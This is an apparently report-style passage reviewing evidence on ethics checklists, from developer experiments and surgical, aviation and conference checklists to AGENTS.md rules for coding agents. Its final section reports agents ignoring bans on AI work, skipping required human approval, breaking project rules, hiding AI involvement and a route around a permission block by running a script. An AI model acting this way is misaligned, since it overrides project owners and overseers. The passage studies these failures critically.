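Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, measured both the columns and the gap. Their participants were not experts. They used a simple web tool to build a loan approval model from 10,000 real US mortgage records, by ticking the features they wanted and choosing one of three types of model. The instructions told them to aim for the best performance within 10 minutes. (The paper's discussion of its limitations gives five.)

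Half of the participants saw only performance scores and example predictions. The others also saw a warning if they ticked race, gender or ethnicity: "Caution: You have selected training fields that can potentially introduce bias into the model." They could ignore it. After training a model, these participants also saw a chart of the share of qualified people it approved in each group.

| Average per participant | Without warning or chart | With both |
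|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features used, out of three | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 14.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Moral acceptability of own model, from 1 to 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 |
| Usability of the tool, from 0 to 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 |

The first two differences are very unlikely to be chance. The other two could be.

This is a clearer improvement than Retrograde's, but nobody can tell which part of the intervention produced it. The warning may have led people to untick race, and the chart may have led them to try other models until the bars were nearly level. Alternatively, one of the two may have produced most of the improvement. A third group given only the warning would have helped to separate their effects. The chart also displayed the measure Li and Toxtli-Hernández used to judge fairness, so only these participants could see how they were doing on it.

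The researchers recruited 48 people and excluded 14 for failing attention checks or not following the instructions, which left 17 in each group. Such exclusions are normal in online experiments, but people who don't read instructions may also be the ones who don't read warnings, and an employer can't exclude them.

People with the fairer models rated them as less acceptable, though the difference isn't statistically reliable. Retrograde's users had similar doubts. A company that judged its ethics tools by asking developers how confident they felt might conclude that a useful tool had made things worse.

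### A story or a toolkit

Dong and colleagues worked with 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience. In the first session, each built a model without help. In the second, at least a day later and with different data, six began by reading a short text about unfairness. The version for a loan task described the history of bias in lending and gave a figure for how many women would have received an unfair offer. The other six used Aequitas, a free toolkit that measures how a model treats different groups.

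The researchers watched each session and counted how many of 12 responsible practices they saw, such as examining subgroups in the data or checking the results for bias. They used the list to score the sessions and did not test its effect on participants, so the study is not evidence for or against handing out a checklist.

The average number of practices rose from 2.8 to 5.7 among people who read the text and from 3.7 to 8.1 among people with the toolkit. To judge the models, the researchers divided the share of positive predictions that were wrong in the disadvantaged group by the same share in the other group, so a ratio of 1 means equality. The ratio fell from 2.05 to 1.65 with the text, which could be due to chance, and from 2.45 to 1.18 with the toolkit, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

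The main weakness is the order of the sessions. Everybody worked without help first, so they had all practiced by the time they got help, and some of the improvement looks like the result of that practice. In the first session, only one of the 12 people compared different types of model, an ordinary step in building any model. In the second session, ten did. The text or the toolkit may have encouraged this, and one participant said the text did, but having done a similar task before may also have contributed.

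Practice is less likely to explain the checks for bias. Nobody checked for bias in the first session, but in the second, four of the six people who had read the text did, as did all six who had the toolkit. The toolkit group's checks were almost guaranteed, because Aequitas is a tool for checking bias, so the change in the models is better evidence that the toolkit helped.

The text and the toolkit are hard to compare because half of the people who read the text were women, while everyone who used the toolkit was a man. All three women said they could relate to the disadvantaged group the text described. Toolkit users' ratings of mental demand rose by 1.3 points and their ratings of effort by 1.8 points on a seven-point scale, while the text caused no clear increase in either.

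Like the Volkswagen result, the result for the text suggests that a concrete case gets people's attention. But attention alone didn't clearly produce fairer models, perhaps because readers had no convenient way to measure what they wanted to fix.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Intervention | Participants | Outcome | Result | Behaviour or opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heger and colleagues | Answering 51 questions about a dataset | 14 practitioners at one company | Answers and views | Missed the link with responsible AI until prompted | Mostly opinion |
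| Boyd | Reading a datasheet | 23 engineers | Raising an ethical issue while working | 7 of 11 with it, 4 of 12 without | Behaviour, but only what people said during an exercise |
| McNamara and colleagues | Reading the ACM code | 63 students, 105 professionals | Choices in 11 scenarios | No detectable difference | Stated intentions |
| Harrison and colleagues | Notes throughout, at the end or never | 51 data scientists | Using race or gender in a model | 5, 11 and 12 of 17 | Both |
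| Li and Toxtli-Hernández | Warning and chart | 34 non-experts | Sensitive features and equal opportunity gap | 1.12 against 2.35 features, 4.7 against 14.2 points | Both |
| Dong and colleagues | Short text | 6 data scientists | Responsible practices and fairness of the model | 2.8 to 5.7 practices, no clear change in fairness | Both |
| Dong and colleagues | Aequitas toolkit | 6 data scientists | Responsible practices and fairness of the model | 3.7 to 8.1 practices, fairer models | Both |

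### Timing and specificity

General advice before the work probably has little effect on what developers do, while a precise prompt during the work probably has a large effect. The table is consistent with this pattern, but only part of it has direct support.

Only Harrison and colleagues varied the timing and kept the content the same, so the case for early prompts depends largely on the difference between 5 and 11 people. A plausible reason for that difference is that, by the end, the late group had built models around race and gender and would have had to redo work. Activity logs show that these participants were still trying late in the task. They did their most intensive reworking in the last fifth, on models whose inputs they had already settled.

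A team that fills in a checklist on the morning of a release is in the same position as the late group. This supports the practitioners who told Madaio and colleagues that they wanted checklist items at pause points throughout a project. For the bank, a question about which columns could act as proxies for sex belongs in the meeting where the team chooses the model's inputs.

The evidence on specificity is weaker, because no study compared a vague warning with a precise one shown at the same point in the work. The ACM code and Retrograde's notes differ in much more than precision. Removing a column takes a few seconds and carries no risk for the data scientist, while refusing to write cheating software could get a developer fired. Prompts may work mainly where the right action is easy and low-risk.

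People also seem more likely to act on a warning when the action is obvious. Retrograde's notes flagged both race and possible stand-ins for it, but people were less sure how to respond to the stand-ins. Eight of the 17 who saw the notes throughout still used ZIP code, compared with nine of those who saw none. People will probably act on a checklist item like "Have we removed race from the inputs?", but doing so may leave the model as unfair as before.

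### What a deadline might change

In all five experiments, people worked alone on an exercise, in one or two sittings. Li and Toxtli-Hernández set a time limit, but no product depended on the result. Dong and colleagues describe their findings as an upper bound, because participants didn't have to balance fairness against the other demands of a job. They also switched off the notebook's AI features, so their results may not carry over to people who let an AI write most of the code.

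Heger's participants worked in the conditions closest to normal, answering questions about their own datasets while doing their ordinary jobs. They were also the ones who treated the questions as paperwork. The study didn't measure effects on products, so it doesn't refute the experiments with more encouraging results, but it is a reason to expect smaller effects at work than in an exercise.

Another difference is that nobody in these studies faced the same prompt across many projects. Boyd suspects that people asked the same question at every meeting would eventually answer "no" out of habit, and suggests asking at irregular intervals instead. That is sensible for a reminder but would work badly for a release gate, which has to apply every time.

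The experiments also left out everyone who might object. A data scientist can drop race from a practice model without persuading anyone, but at the bank the same person might have to tell the head of data science that the model will be less accurate and a week late. One of Boyd's engineers raised this concern, saying, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

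## What do checklists in surgery, aviation and research publishing show?

The studies of developers have not settled whether ethics checklists work, so the case for them still rests partly on the comparison with surgery that Patil and colleagues took from Gawande. Researchers have studied the use of checklists in hospitals, airlines and research conferences, and the results are more mixed than the comparison suggests.

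### Fewer deaths in eight hospitals

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed patients at eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and rural Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist.

Surgical teams go through the list aloud three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Many items cover simple facts, such as whether the patient has an allergy. Others prompt the team to brief each other, so before the first cut everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps.

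Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Some of the improvement probably came from giving antibiotics on time. Patients who need them should get them within the hour before the first cut, and the share who did rose from 56% to 83%. Three hospitals had to move this job from the wards, where delays were common, to the operating theatre, so the checklist led hospitals to reorganise their work as well as reminding staff what to do. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Excluding that hospital, complications still fell from about 10% to 7%.

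Staff at another hospital already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, which is harder to explain. The conversations may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them, and something else at the hospital may have changed.

### No clear effect in Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards.

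| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Share of day surgery | About 10% | About 61% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a drop in deaths close to the first study's near-halving, but not a smaller benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from about 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. A 20% reduction would mean roughly 150 fewer deaths across the province in three months, so the study doesn't show that the checklist is useless.

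### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, which makes it hard to separate its effect from that of other changes. Haynes and colleagues decided against randomly assigning the checklist to some operating theatres because staff who learned it in one would have carried the habits to another. They kept the study under a year to limit the effect of longer-term trends.

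People may also work more carefully when they know they are being studied. A data collector watched 37.5% of the operations in the eight hospitals, and the results held up after the researchers allowed for this. But everyone at those hospitals could have known about the study, even when no observer was in the room. The Ontario researchers used records that hospitals already kept, so their study gave surgeons no such reason to be careful.

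The Ontario study's design has the same weakness, but the likely bias runs the other way. Surgical results tend to improve over time, as Urbach and colleagues point out, so this trend should have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

The two groups of hospitals also introduced their checklists differently. Each of the eight had a local leader and the support of its management, and the researchers visited to tell it where its care was falling short. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals offered education or other special help, but the province did not require team training. After June 2010, the Ontario hospitals' combined reported use of the checklist never fell below 98% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, wrote an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist expressed doubt about the reported compliance in a piece titled *Self-reported '100%' compliance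 unlikely*.

Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the surgical checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The risk of death fell only among patients with a complete checklist. Completing the checklist may not fully explain this difference, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip items, so the patients with incomplete checklists were probably in more danger to begin with.

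Finally, Ontario had less room for improvement. Most of its operations were day surgery, and a fifth were on eyes. The results of the two studies are closer if we count only the first study's four hospitals in richer countries, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could be due to chance. Complications at those hospitals fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Trained staff counted the complications at those hospitals, while the Ontario study relied on administrative records, which can miss them.

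Later reviews have not settled the matter. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three analyses that pooled earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but they relied mostly on studies without random assignment, and González Mariño rated confidence in their results "critically low". A few randomised trials run since then favour the checklist, although most of the patients were in one trial. A review of 25 studies, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, found fewer complications in poorer settings but no apparent effect in developed countries.

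*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviews 300 studies, only 38% of which gave any description of how teams completed the checklist. In those that did, the checklist was more clearly linked to better communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than to fewer complications or deaths. The checklist may therefore be better at getting people to talk than at preventing harm, or communication may be easier to improve. Either way, a software company whose staff talked more about ethics after adopting a checklist would still have to find out whether its products had improved.

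### How pilots shortened the list

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from aviation, where pilots had misused it in many ways. In *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), Degani and Wiener describe watching 42 crews at a US airline on 72 flights, without telling them what the observations were for. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched accident reports.

Pilots usually set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out each checklist item, and the other checks it and replies. The checklist is meant to catch steps they forgot, and each pilot can catch the other's mistakes.

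In practice, some pilots touched the card without taking it out of its slot, or took it out at night and left the light off. They were reciting from memory, which the card is meant to make unnecessary. Others called several items at once and got a string of replies. Some pilots reading the list never looked up to check their partner's work, and the partner often gave the right reply without checking the control. When the list was long, crews used it to set up the aircraft, so they had no later check to catch a skipped step.

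This kind of failure was one of the reasons Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed shortly after lifting off from Dallas-Fort Worth. The crew had not extended the flaps, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. On the cockpit recording, one officer calls "flaps" and another gives the correct reply less than a second later, too soon to have checked much. An automatic warning should have caught the mistake, but a component had failed. The bank could have the same problem if the script crashes and its staff tick the fairness question because they assume it ran.

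Degani and Wiener proposed eleven guidelines, several of which would suit an ethics checklist:

- The reply should give the value that the pilot sees, such as an altimeter reading, because "checked" is too easy to say. The bank's equivalent would be "equal opportunity gap 4.1 points, model version 4.2".
- Designers should split long lists. Some aircraft had 76 items to check before starting the engines.
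- The most critical items should come first, since an interruption becomes more likely as the crew works down the list.
- Crews should finish critical lists well before take-off, while there is time to fix a mistake.
- The last item should be an announcement that the list is complete, so that nobody has to guess.

They also recommended repeating a few "killer items", which can cause an accident on their own if missed, and admitted that this conflicts with keeping lists short. If crews check too many things twice, they may stop taking either check seriously.

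Postponed items can also be forgotten. One crew noticed during its checks in Denver that nobody had fuelled the plane yet, carried on with the rest of the list, and took off without the fuel. The second officer noticed about ten minutes later. A paper list can't remind anyone to go back to an item, but a software team can turn every unfinished question into an open task that blocks the release.

Degani and Wiener observed crews at only one airline, and they did not estimate how often crews took each shortcut or test whether their guidelines reduced mistakes. But the crews were trained professionals whose own lives were at stake, so software teams would probably take at least as many shortcuts with an ethics checklist.

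### What conference checklists changed

Checklists at research conferences are a closer model for software than surgical checklists are. Authors complete a form about their own work, usually near a deadline, and may never learn whether a careless answer hurt anyone.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made authors complete a reproducibility checklist in 2019. It covered what other researchers would need to repeat a result, such as the code and a clear description of the method. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 74.4% of final papers came with code in 2019, compared with less than half in 2018.

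The checklist was probably only partly responsible. NeurIPS had also adopted a policy of expecting code with accepted papers that presented experiments on new algorithms. ICML, a similar conference, reached 67% in 2019 with a policy that strongly encouraged code, a year before it adapted the NeurIPS checklist. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the whole programme had improved the quality of papers.

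They did check one kind of "yes", the claim that code had been supplied with the first submission. About 40% of authors made this claim, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those papers. A manager who relied on the form alone would have counted every "yes", although some reviewers may have missed code that was there.

Reviewers don't always check an answer when they can. They reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, but they looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for judging the paper.

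Four conferences on language technology used a similar checklist in 2020 and 2021. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed answers for 10,405 submissions and compared them with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Eight of the ten comparable items seemed to have become more common. Researchers had checked the older papers by hand, while authors described the newer ones themselves, so generous self-assessment may explain some of the increase. Reporting then hardly changed from one conference to the next, so any effect of the checklist seems to have come early.

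Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with all "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box because they could not submit without completing the form. If so, reviewers were judging the papers rather than the checklist answers, but the form was not a reliable record of what the papers contained.

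Authors had to answer the questions but did not have to do what the questions described. Among submissions with newly collected data, about one in 11 neither shared the data nor described the collection method. The conferences accepted 29% of these, compared with 39% of submissions overall. An honest "no" may have counted against a paper, but it did not block acceptance as a release gate would.

### When ethics joined the list

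The conferences' current form covers both ethics and reproducibility, so researchers' answers on the two can be compared. Jinnath and Zhao's study of the EMNLP 2025 answers found that authors said "yes" more often to the technical questions than to the ethical ones. They report that 53% of authors dismissed potential risks of their work. That is a high figure for a field that builds systems for reading and writing human language, though the dismissal may be fair for a few papers.

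Authors who said they had not discussed risks were supposed to explain why, but 17.1% left the space blank. The figure was 3.1% for the question about using AI assistants. Perhaps authors expected objections to their use of AI but not to a missing discussion of harm.

Some authors also answered "yes" when asked whether they had discussed risks, but pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical limitations. In 15.5% of main-track checklists, authors contradicted themselves, for example by saying they had used no datasets or similar materials and then that they had documented them. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 6%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the follow-up questions after a "no", a simple change that would prevent this kind of contradiction but would not make authors think about harm.

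These authors apparently knew that the conference would publish their answers. Magnusson and colleagues had recommended publication to make authors more accountable. It may have helped, but there is no comparison with a year when the answers weren't published. Publication also lets people read the answers but doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

### An AI assistant that reads the answers

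One way to get every answer read is to use an AI system. At NeurIPS 2024, authors could volunteer to have a language model check their papers against the conference's checklist before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports on 234 papers. In a follow-up survey, over 70% of authors found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers.

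This is more promising than the reviewers' verdict in 2019, partly because the comments arrived while authors could still act on them. But the authors had volunteered, and their stated plans to revise are weaker evidence than improved papers would be. Of 52 responses about problems with the assistant, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 said it was too strict. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so such mistakes are probably rarer now.

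Better models won't remove the temptation to tailor answers to the AI assistant that checks them. If an assistant judges an answer by how complete it sounds, an author can describe a careful consent procedure that never took place. The assistant would need the consent forms to detect this, and somebody would still have to confirm that the forms were genuine. An assistant is therefore more useful for helping honest authors find gaps than for deciding who passes.

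### Which conditions carry over?

The surgical list works best as a memory aid when the team knows the correct action and learns of a mistake quickly. Everyone agrees that a sponge should not stay inside the patient, and the team discovers a wrong count before the patient leaves the room. Some ethics items nearly meet both conditions. The table applies these conditions to questions the bank might ask.

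| Question | Does the team know the right action? | When would a mistake show? |
|---|---|---|
| Can we switch the model off? | Yes | Within minutes, if the team practises |
| Can we delete someone's data? | Yes, once a lawyer has set the deadline | As soon as a test searches for a deleted record |
| Can refused applicants appeal? | Mostly, though a fair hearing takes judgement | Within weeks, if someone reviews the appeals |
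| Is the model fair to women and men? | Only after choosing a definition of fairness | After months or years, and perhaps never for people the bank refused |
| Have we heard from the people affected? | No, since there is no agreed point at which a team has heard enough | Possibly never |

The comparison with surgery fits the first two questions, because the bank knows what to do and mainly needs to make sure that somebody does it. For the last two, a list can start a discussion, but the success of checklists in surgery gives little reason to expect the discussion to end in the right decision.

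A team can sometimes move a question up the table. Once the bank has chosen a definition of fairness and a limit on the gap between groups, calculating that gap before each release is a known step with a fairly quick result. The bank can also get feedback sooner by phoning a sample of refused applicants each month.

The other two conditions depend more on how a team uses the list than on the questions. A surgical team pauses together, and its members know different things. The anaesthetist may be worried about the patient's heart while the nurse has noticed that an instrument is missing. A data scientist who completes deon's questions alone has neither the shared pause nor the knowledge of colleagues. The bank could copy the surgical pause by having the data scientist, a loan officer and the head of complaints each name one worry before a release. This would take a few minutes in a meeting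 they probably already attend.

The pause also needs to come early, as the experiment with Retrograde's warnings suggested. If a surgeon learns before the first cut that the patient hasn't had antibiotics, the surgeon can still wait for them.

A second person should then read the answer and look at what it describes. Many conference reviewers did not open the code, and some pilots listened for the right word without looking at the controls. At the bank, Tom Reid, who approves the appeals item, could read it aloud while Helen Marsh, who runs the appeals process, opens the log and gives the longest reply time. He would look at the log himself before signing. This check takes much longer than reading a column of ticks, so the bank should save it for the few items whose failure would do serious harm.

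## What happens when the ethical rules are written for an AI system?

Pilots, surgeons and conference authors can read a checklist, but much new code now comes from coding agents, which read a project's files, write code and run commands. The code-sharing site GitHub hosts nearly a million pull requests written by AI, according to *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026).

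Developers write rules for these agents in configuration files kept in the repository beside the code. The best known is `AGENTS.md`, a Markdown file like the one deon generates. Over 60,000 open-source projects used it by May 2026, as Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) note in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*.

### Requests and controls

When a session starts, the agent's software finds the file and adds its text to the prompt, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026). *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that two popular agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, put the text into a user message, as if the user had typed it. Claude Code adds a line telling the model to follow the instructions exactly. But the rules are still only text that the model processes along with the user's request and everything else it reads,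 so it may not follow them.

Other configuration files contain controls that software enforces. A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set moment, such as before every commit (a saved change to the code). A permission setting lists actions that the agent's software will block or hold until a person approves them. For example, the bank could write "Never read the password file, and ask before publishing changes" in `AGENTS.md`, or put this in Claude Code's settings:

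```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push:*)"]
  }
}
```

Projects often keep passwords in a file called `.env`, and `git push` sends changes to the shared copy of the code. The sentence in `AGENTS.md` works only if the model follows it, whereas the settings make the software around the model block the action.

Controls work only for actions that a program can recognise, and no permission setting corresponds to "treat applicants fairly". They also cover only the routes that somebody thought of, so an agent blocked from opening a password file might still read it by running a script.

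### What developers write

In *Ethics by Configuration*, the largest study of ethics in these files, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public GitHub repositories, collected in August 2026. They counted a statement as ethics-related if it matched one of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and found at least one such statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories.

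| Principle | Share of files | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting anything |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Report failures and skipped steps |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of code and logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Don't weaken a test to make it pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make all interface text translatable |
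| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer the user options instead of steering them |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Report judgement calls so that the user can override them |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the number of pull requests that volunteers have to review |

There were too many files to read by hand, so the researchers split them into 229,816 sections and gave each section to two open-source language models with definitions of the principles. A file counted as ethics-related if either model flagged any part of it. To check the method, three of the researchers read 1,055 files themselves. They estimated that about 85% of the flagged files were ethics-related and that the models found about 89% of the ethics-related files. These errors nearly cancel out, so the true share of ethics-related files is probably about 38%. The models were less reliable at assigning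 principles, especially human-centred values.

A rule counts as a match if its content fits a principle, whatever the reason somebody wrote it. A developer who keeps passwords out of the code may be thinking of customers' privacy or of their own job. One project's settings block a command that discards unsaved work, because the command had "caused work loss multiple times". Customers may benefit whatever the motive, but the 39.4% doesn't measure how many developers were thinking about ethics. DrivenData, which tries to keep ordinary good practice off deon's list, would probably have excluded many of these rules.

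The rules are mostly in prose. Hooks, permission settings and similar structured files made up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files. This may be an underestimate, because a script that blocks a dangerous command may contain no words that a classifier would recognise as ethical. Ethical statements appeared in 55.8% of "skills", which are reusable instructions for one kind of task, compared with 37.1% of project-wide files such as `AGENTS.md`.

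### Approval before, review after

Gao and colleagues then read a sample of the flagged files for each principle. Of the 95 accountability files, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, and only 15 required a person to review its output.

Approval in advance is a limited check because it may not cover how the agent does the work. Suppose the bank's agent asks whether it may fix the missing incomes in the loan data. An engineer could reasonably say yes and, without checking the result, never learn that the agent deleted every incomplete row. The same shortcut removed successful women from the data in the Retrograde experiment.

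The transparency rules mostly required agents to explain their work and report failures honestly. Fifteen of the 95 files dealt with whether to credit the AI, and six of those contained instructions to leave out any sign of its involvement.

None of the 93 fairness files sampled concerned discrimination or bias, although the Australian principle explicitly covers unfair discrimination. The files dealt with translation, accessibility and wording that non-experts can follow, which are worthwhile and easy to turn into engineering tasks. Many of the repositories probably contain tools that make no decisions about people, which would explain part of the gap. Given the sample size, up to about 3% of the fairness files in the whole collection, or roughly 70, could still concern discrimination or bias.

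Across all eight principles, 57% of the samples mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, and 20% mentioned the software's users or society. Gao and colleagues compare this with Widder and Nafus's finding that engineers tend to leave harms further downstream for others to deal with.

### Five names and a vague instruction

At least one rule about discrimination does exist. Treude and colleagues searched for `AGENTS.md` files with ethical content, inspected 25 repositories and published six examples. One example, from GitHub's own awesome-copilot repository, lists five names, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, and instructs the agent to look for "Different outcomes for same qualifications but different names". This is the swap test described earlier, and an agent could turn it into an automated test within minutes.

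In another repository, the agent must "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", such as keeping a human in the loop and being transparent. Treude and colleagues point out that it is unclear what an agent would do differently after reading this. The instruction is as vague as "do no harm", which DrivenData keeps off deon's list.

A specific test can also be wrong for the system being tested. The names suit a system that reads CVs or letters, but the bank's model never receives an applicant's name, so it would pass this test no matter how it treated women.

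### Do agents follow the rules?

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey these files. Other researchers tested this in 2026, mostly with ordinary engineering rules. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), an early study, reports that agents followed the instructions well, based on their activity logs. Later studies that checked individual rules found much more disobedience.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined commits that agents had made in real projects. The researchers used language models to extract instructions from the configuration files and, where possible, to write a short script to check each one. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check against at least one commit, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%.

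Part of this split comes from thin evidence. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. The scripts were a bigger problem, because only 67 of the 94 that a researcher inspected worked as intended. Some treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which lowered measured compliance, while many others passed commits that contained nothing to check, which raised it. The average compliance of 59.8% is therefore only a rough guide.

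The method also can't detect behaviour that leaves no trace in the finished files. Voria and colleagues give the example of the instruction "run the linter" (a program that checks code for common faults). "Ask before you commit" has the same problem, and approval rules like it are the most common accountability rules in Gao's sample.

A second study avoided this problem by recording everything the agents did. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned 823 written rules from 12 open-source projects into automatic checks and gave agents 500 tasks. The agents fixed most of the bugs but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. About half of the violations happened while the agents were still working, for example when they ran tests the wrong way, so a reviewer who saw only the final code would have missed them.

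Some of these failures happened because the agents didn't read the rules. Even with a link to the documentation and an instruction to consult it, agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. When the researchers put all the rules in one local file, compliance rose by almost nine percentage points on average, but many violations remained.

### Adding a step or stopping

Most of Dang's rules were about documentation, style and tests. Yang and colleagues came closer to ethics by testing rules that open-source communities have written about AI. Some communities ban AI contributions, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a critical step to a person. The researchers gave four agents 106 tasks from 49 repositories with such rules. The table shows the lowest and highest share of runs in which an agent complied.

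| Rule | Without help | With the rule quoted in `AGENTS.md` | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refuse the task, because the project bans AI work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a critical step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

The correction was a message with the rule that the agent had just broken and a request to fix its work. This worked well for missing checks and fairly well for disclosure, although one agent often named the wrong company as its maker. It rarely led an agent to withdraw a contribution.

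When their software didn't automatically load the file containing the rule, agents opened it on their own in only 12 of 347 runs. But ignorance of the rule can't fully explain the violations, because quoting the ban made almost no difference. A likely reason is that obeying a ban means not doing what the user just requested, whereas an agent can add a disclosure and still finish the job.

The last row rests on only nine or ten runs per agent, and newer models have come out since. The result is still relevant to the files that Gao and colleagues studied, because a rule requiring approval also requires the agent to stop. The bank therefore has good reason to put "ask before publishing" in its permission settings, where it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. For disclosure and checks, a hook that tests the finished work and returns a specific error message would resemble the correction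 that worked in the experiment.

None of these studies reports separate results for rules against discrimination, so we don't know how often an agent that reads the instruction about names would run the test.

Agents can also follow outdated instructions too closely. As *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* explains, a line in a configuration file often describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line, but is worded as a command. If the bank extends its appeal period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates `AGENTS.md`, an agent may restore the old limit.

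### Testing a model against its developer's rules

Model developers also write rules for their models. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* as its formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Unlike `AGENTS.md`, which an agent reads when it starts work, the constitution is also used to train the model.

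Researchers can turn these rules into tests, much as a software team turns a requirement into acceptance criteria. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took each statement in a company's rules, used a language model to invent situations where it would matter, and kept 20 prompts per statement. They gave the prompts to the company's own model, then asked the same model to judge whether its answers complied. They reasoned that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when the model itself is the judge.

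Anthropic's model did so for about 82% of answers, OpenAI's for 76% and Google's for 64%. The researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures do not measure failure rates in everyday use. The comparison also disadvantages Google, whose rules came from a 2022 paper on an experimental chatbot called Sparrow.

One low score resulted largely from a flaw in the rule. OpenAI's specification told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for being too specific. Training a model to score better on this clause might have made it less useful in an emergency.

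OpenAI has since published its own tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, each with a short note on what counts as compliance. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Only an answer with one haiku passes. GPT-4o, an older model, complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

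GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also got the highest score. Researchers had checked the notes against answers that people had labelled, which makes serious favouritism less likely but doesn't rule it out. The prompts also leave out agents' work with tools, which OpenAI tests internally, so the scores don't show how a model would treat the bank's code.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored particularly high on following its constitution. Companies benefit from such results. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* warns that tight deadlines can lower the quality of tests and that some violations are hard to notice. For example, a user may not realise that a model has manipulated them.

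### When two clauses collide

A model can also break its rules because no answer would satisfy all of them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by generating over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. They gave the requests to 12 models and scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. They measured disagreement among the models by the standard deviation of the scores and treated 1.5 or more as high. For example, scores of 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2.3, while 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 have one of 0.4.

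They also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke it on 9.7% of the requests where the models disagreed most, and on 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When models answer a request very differently, at least one of them should comply with a clear set of rules, so if none does, the problem may be in the rules.

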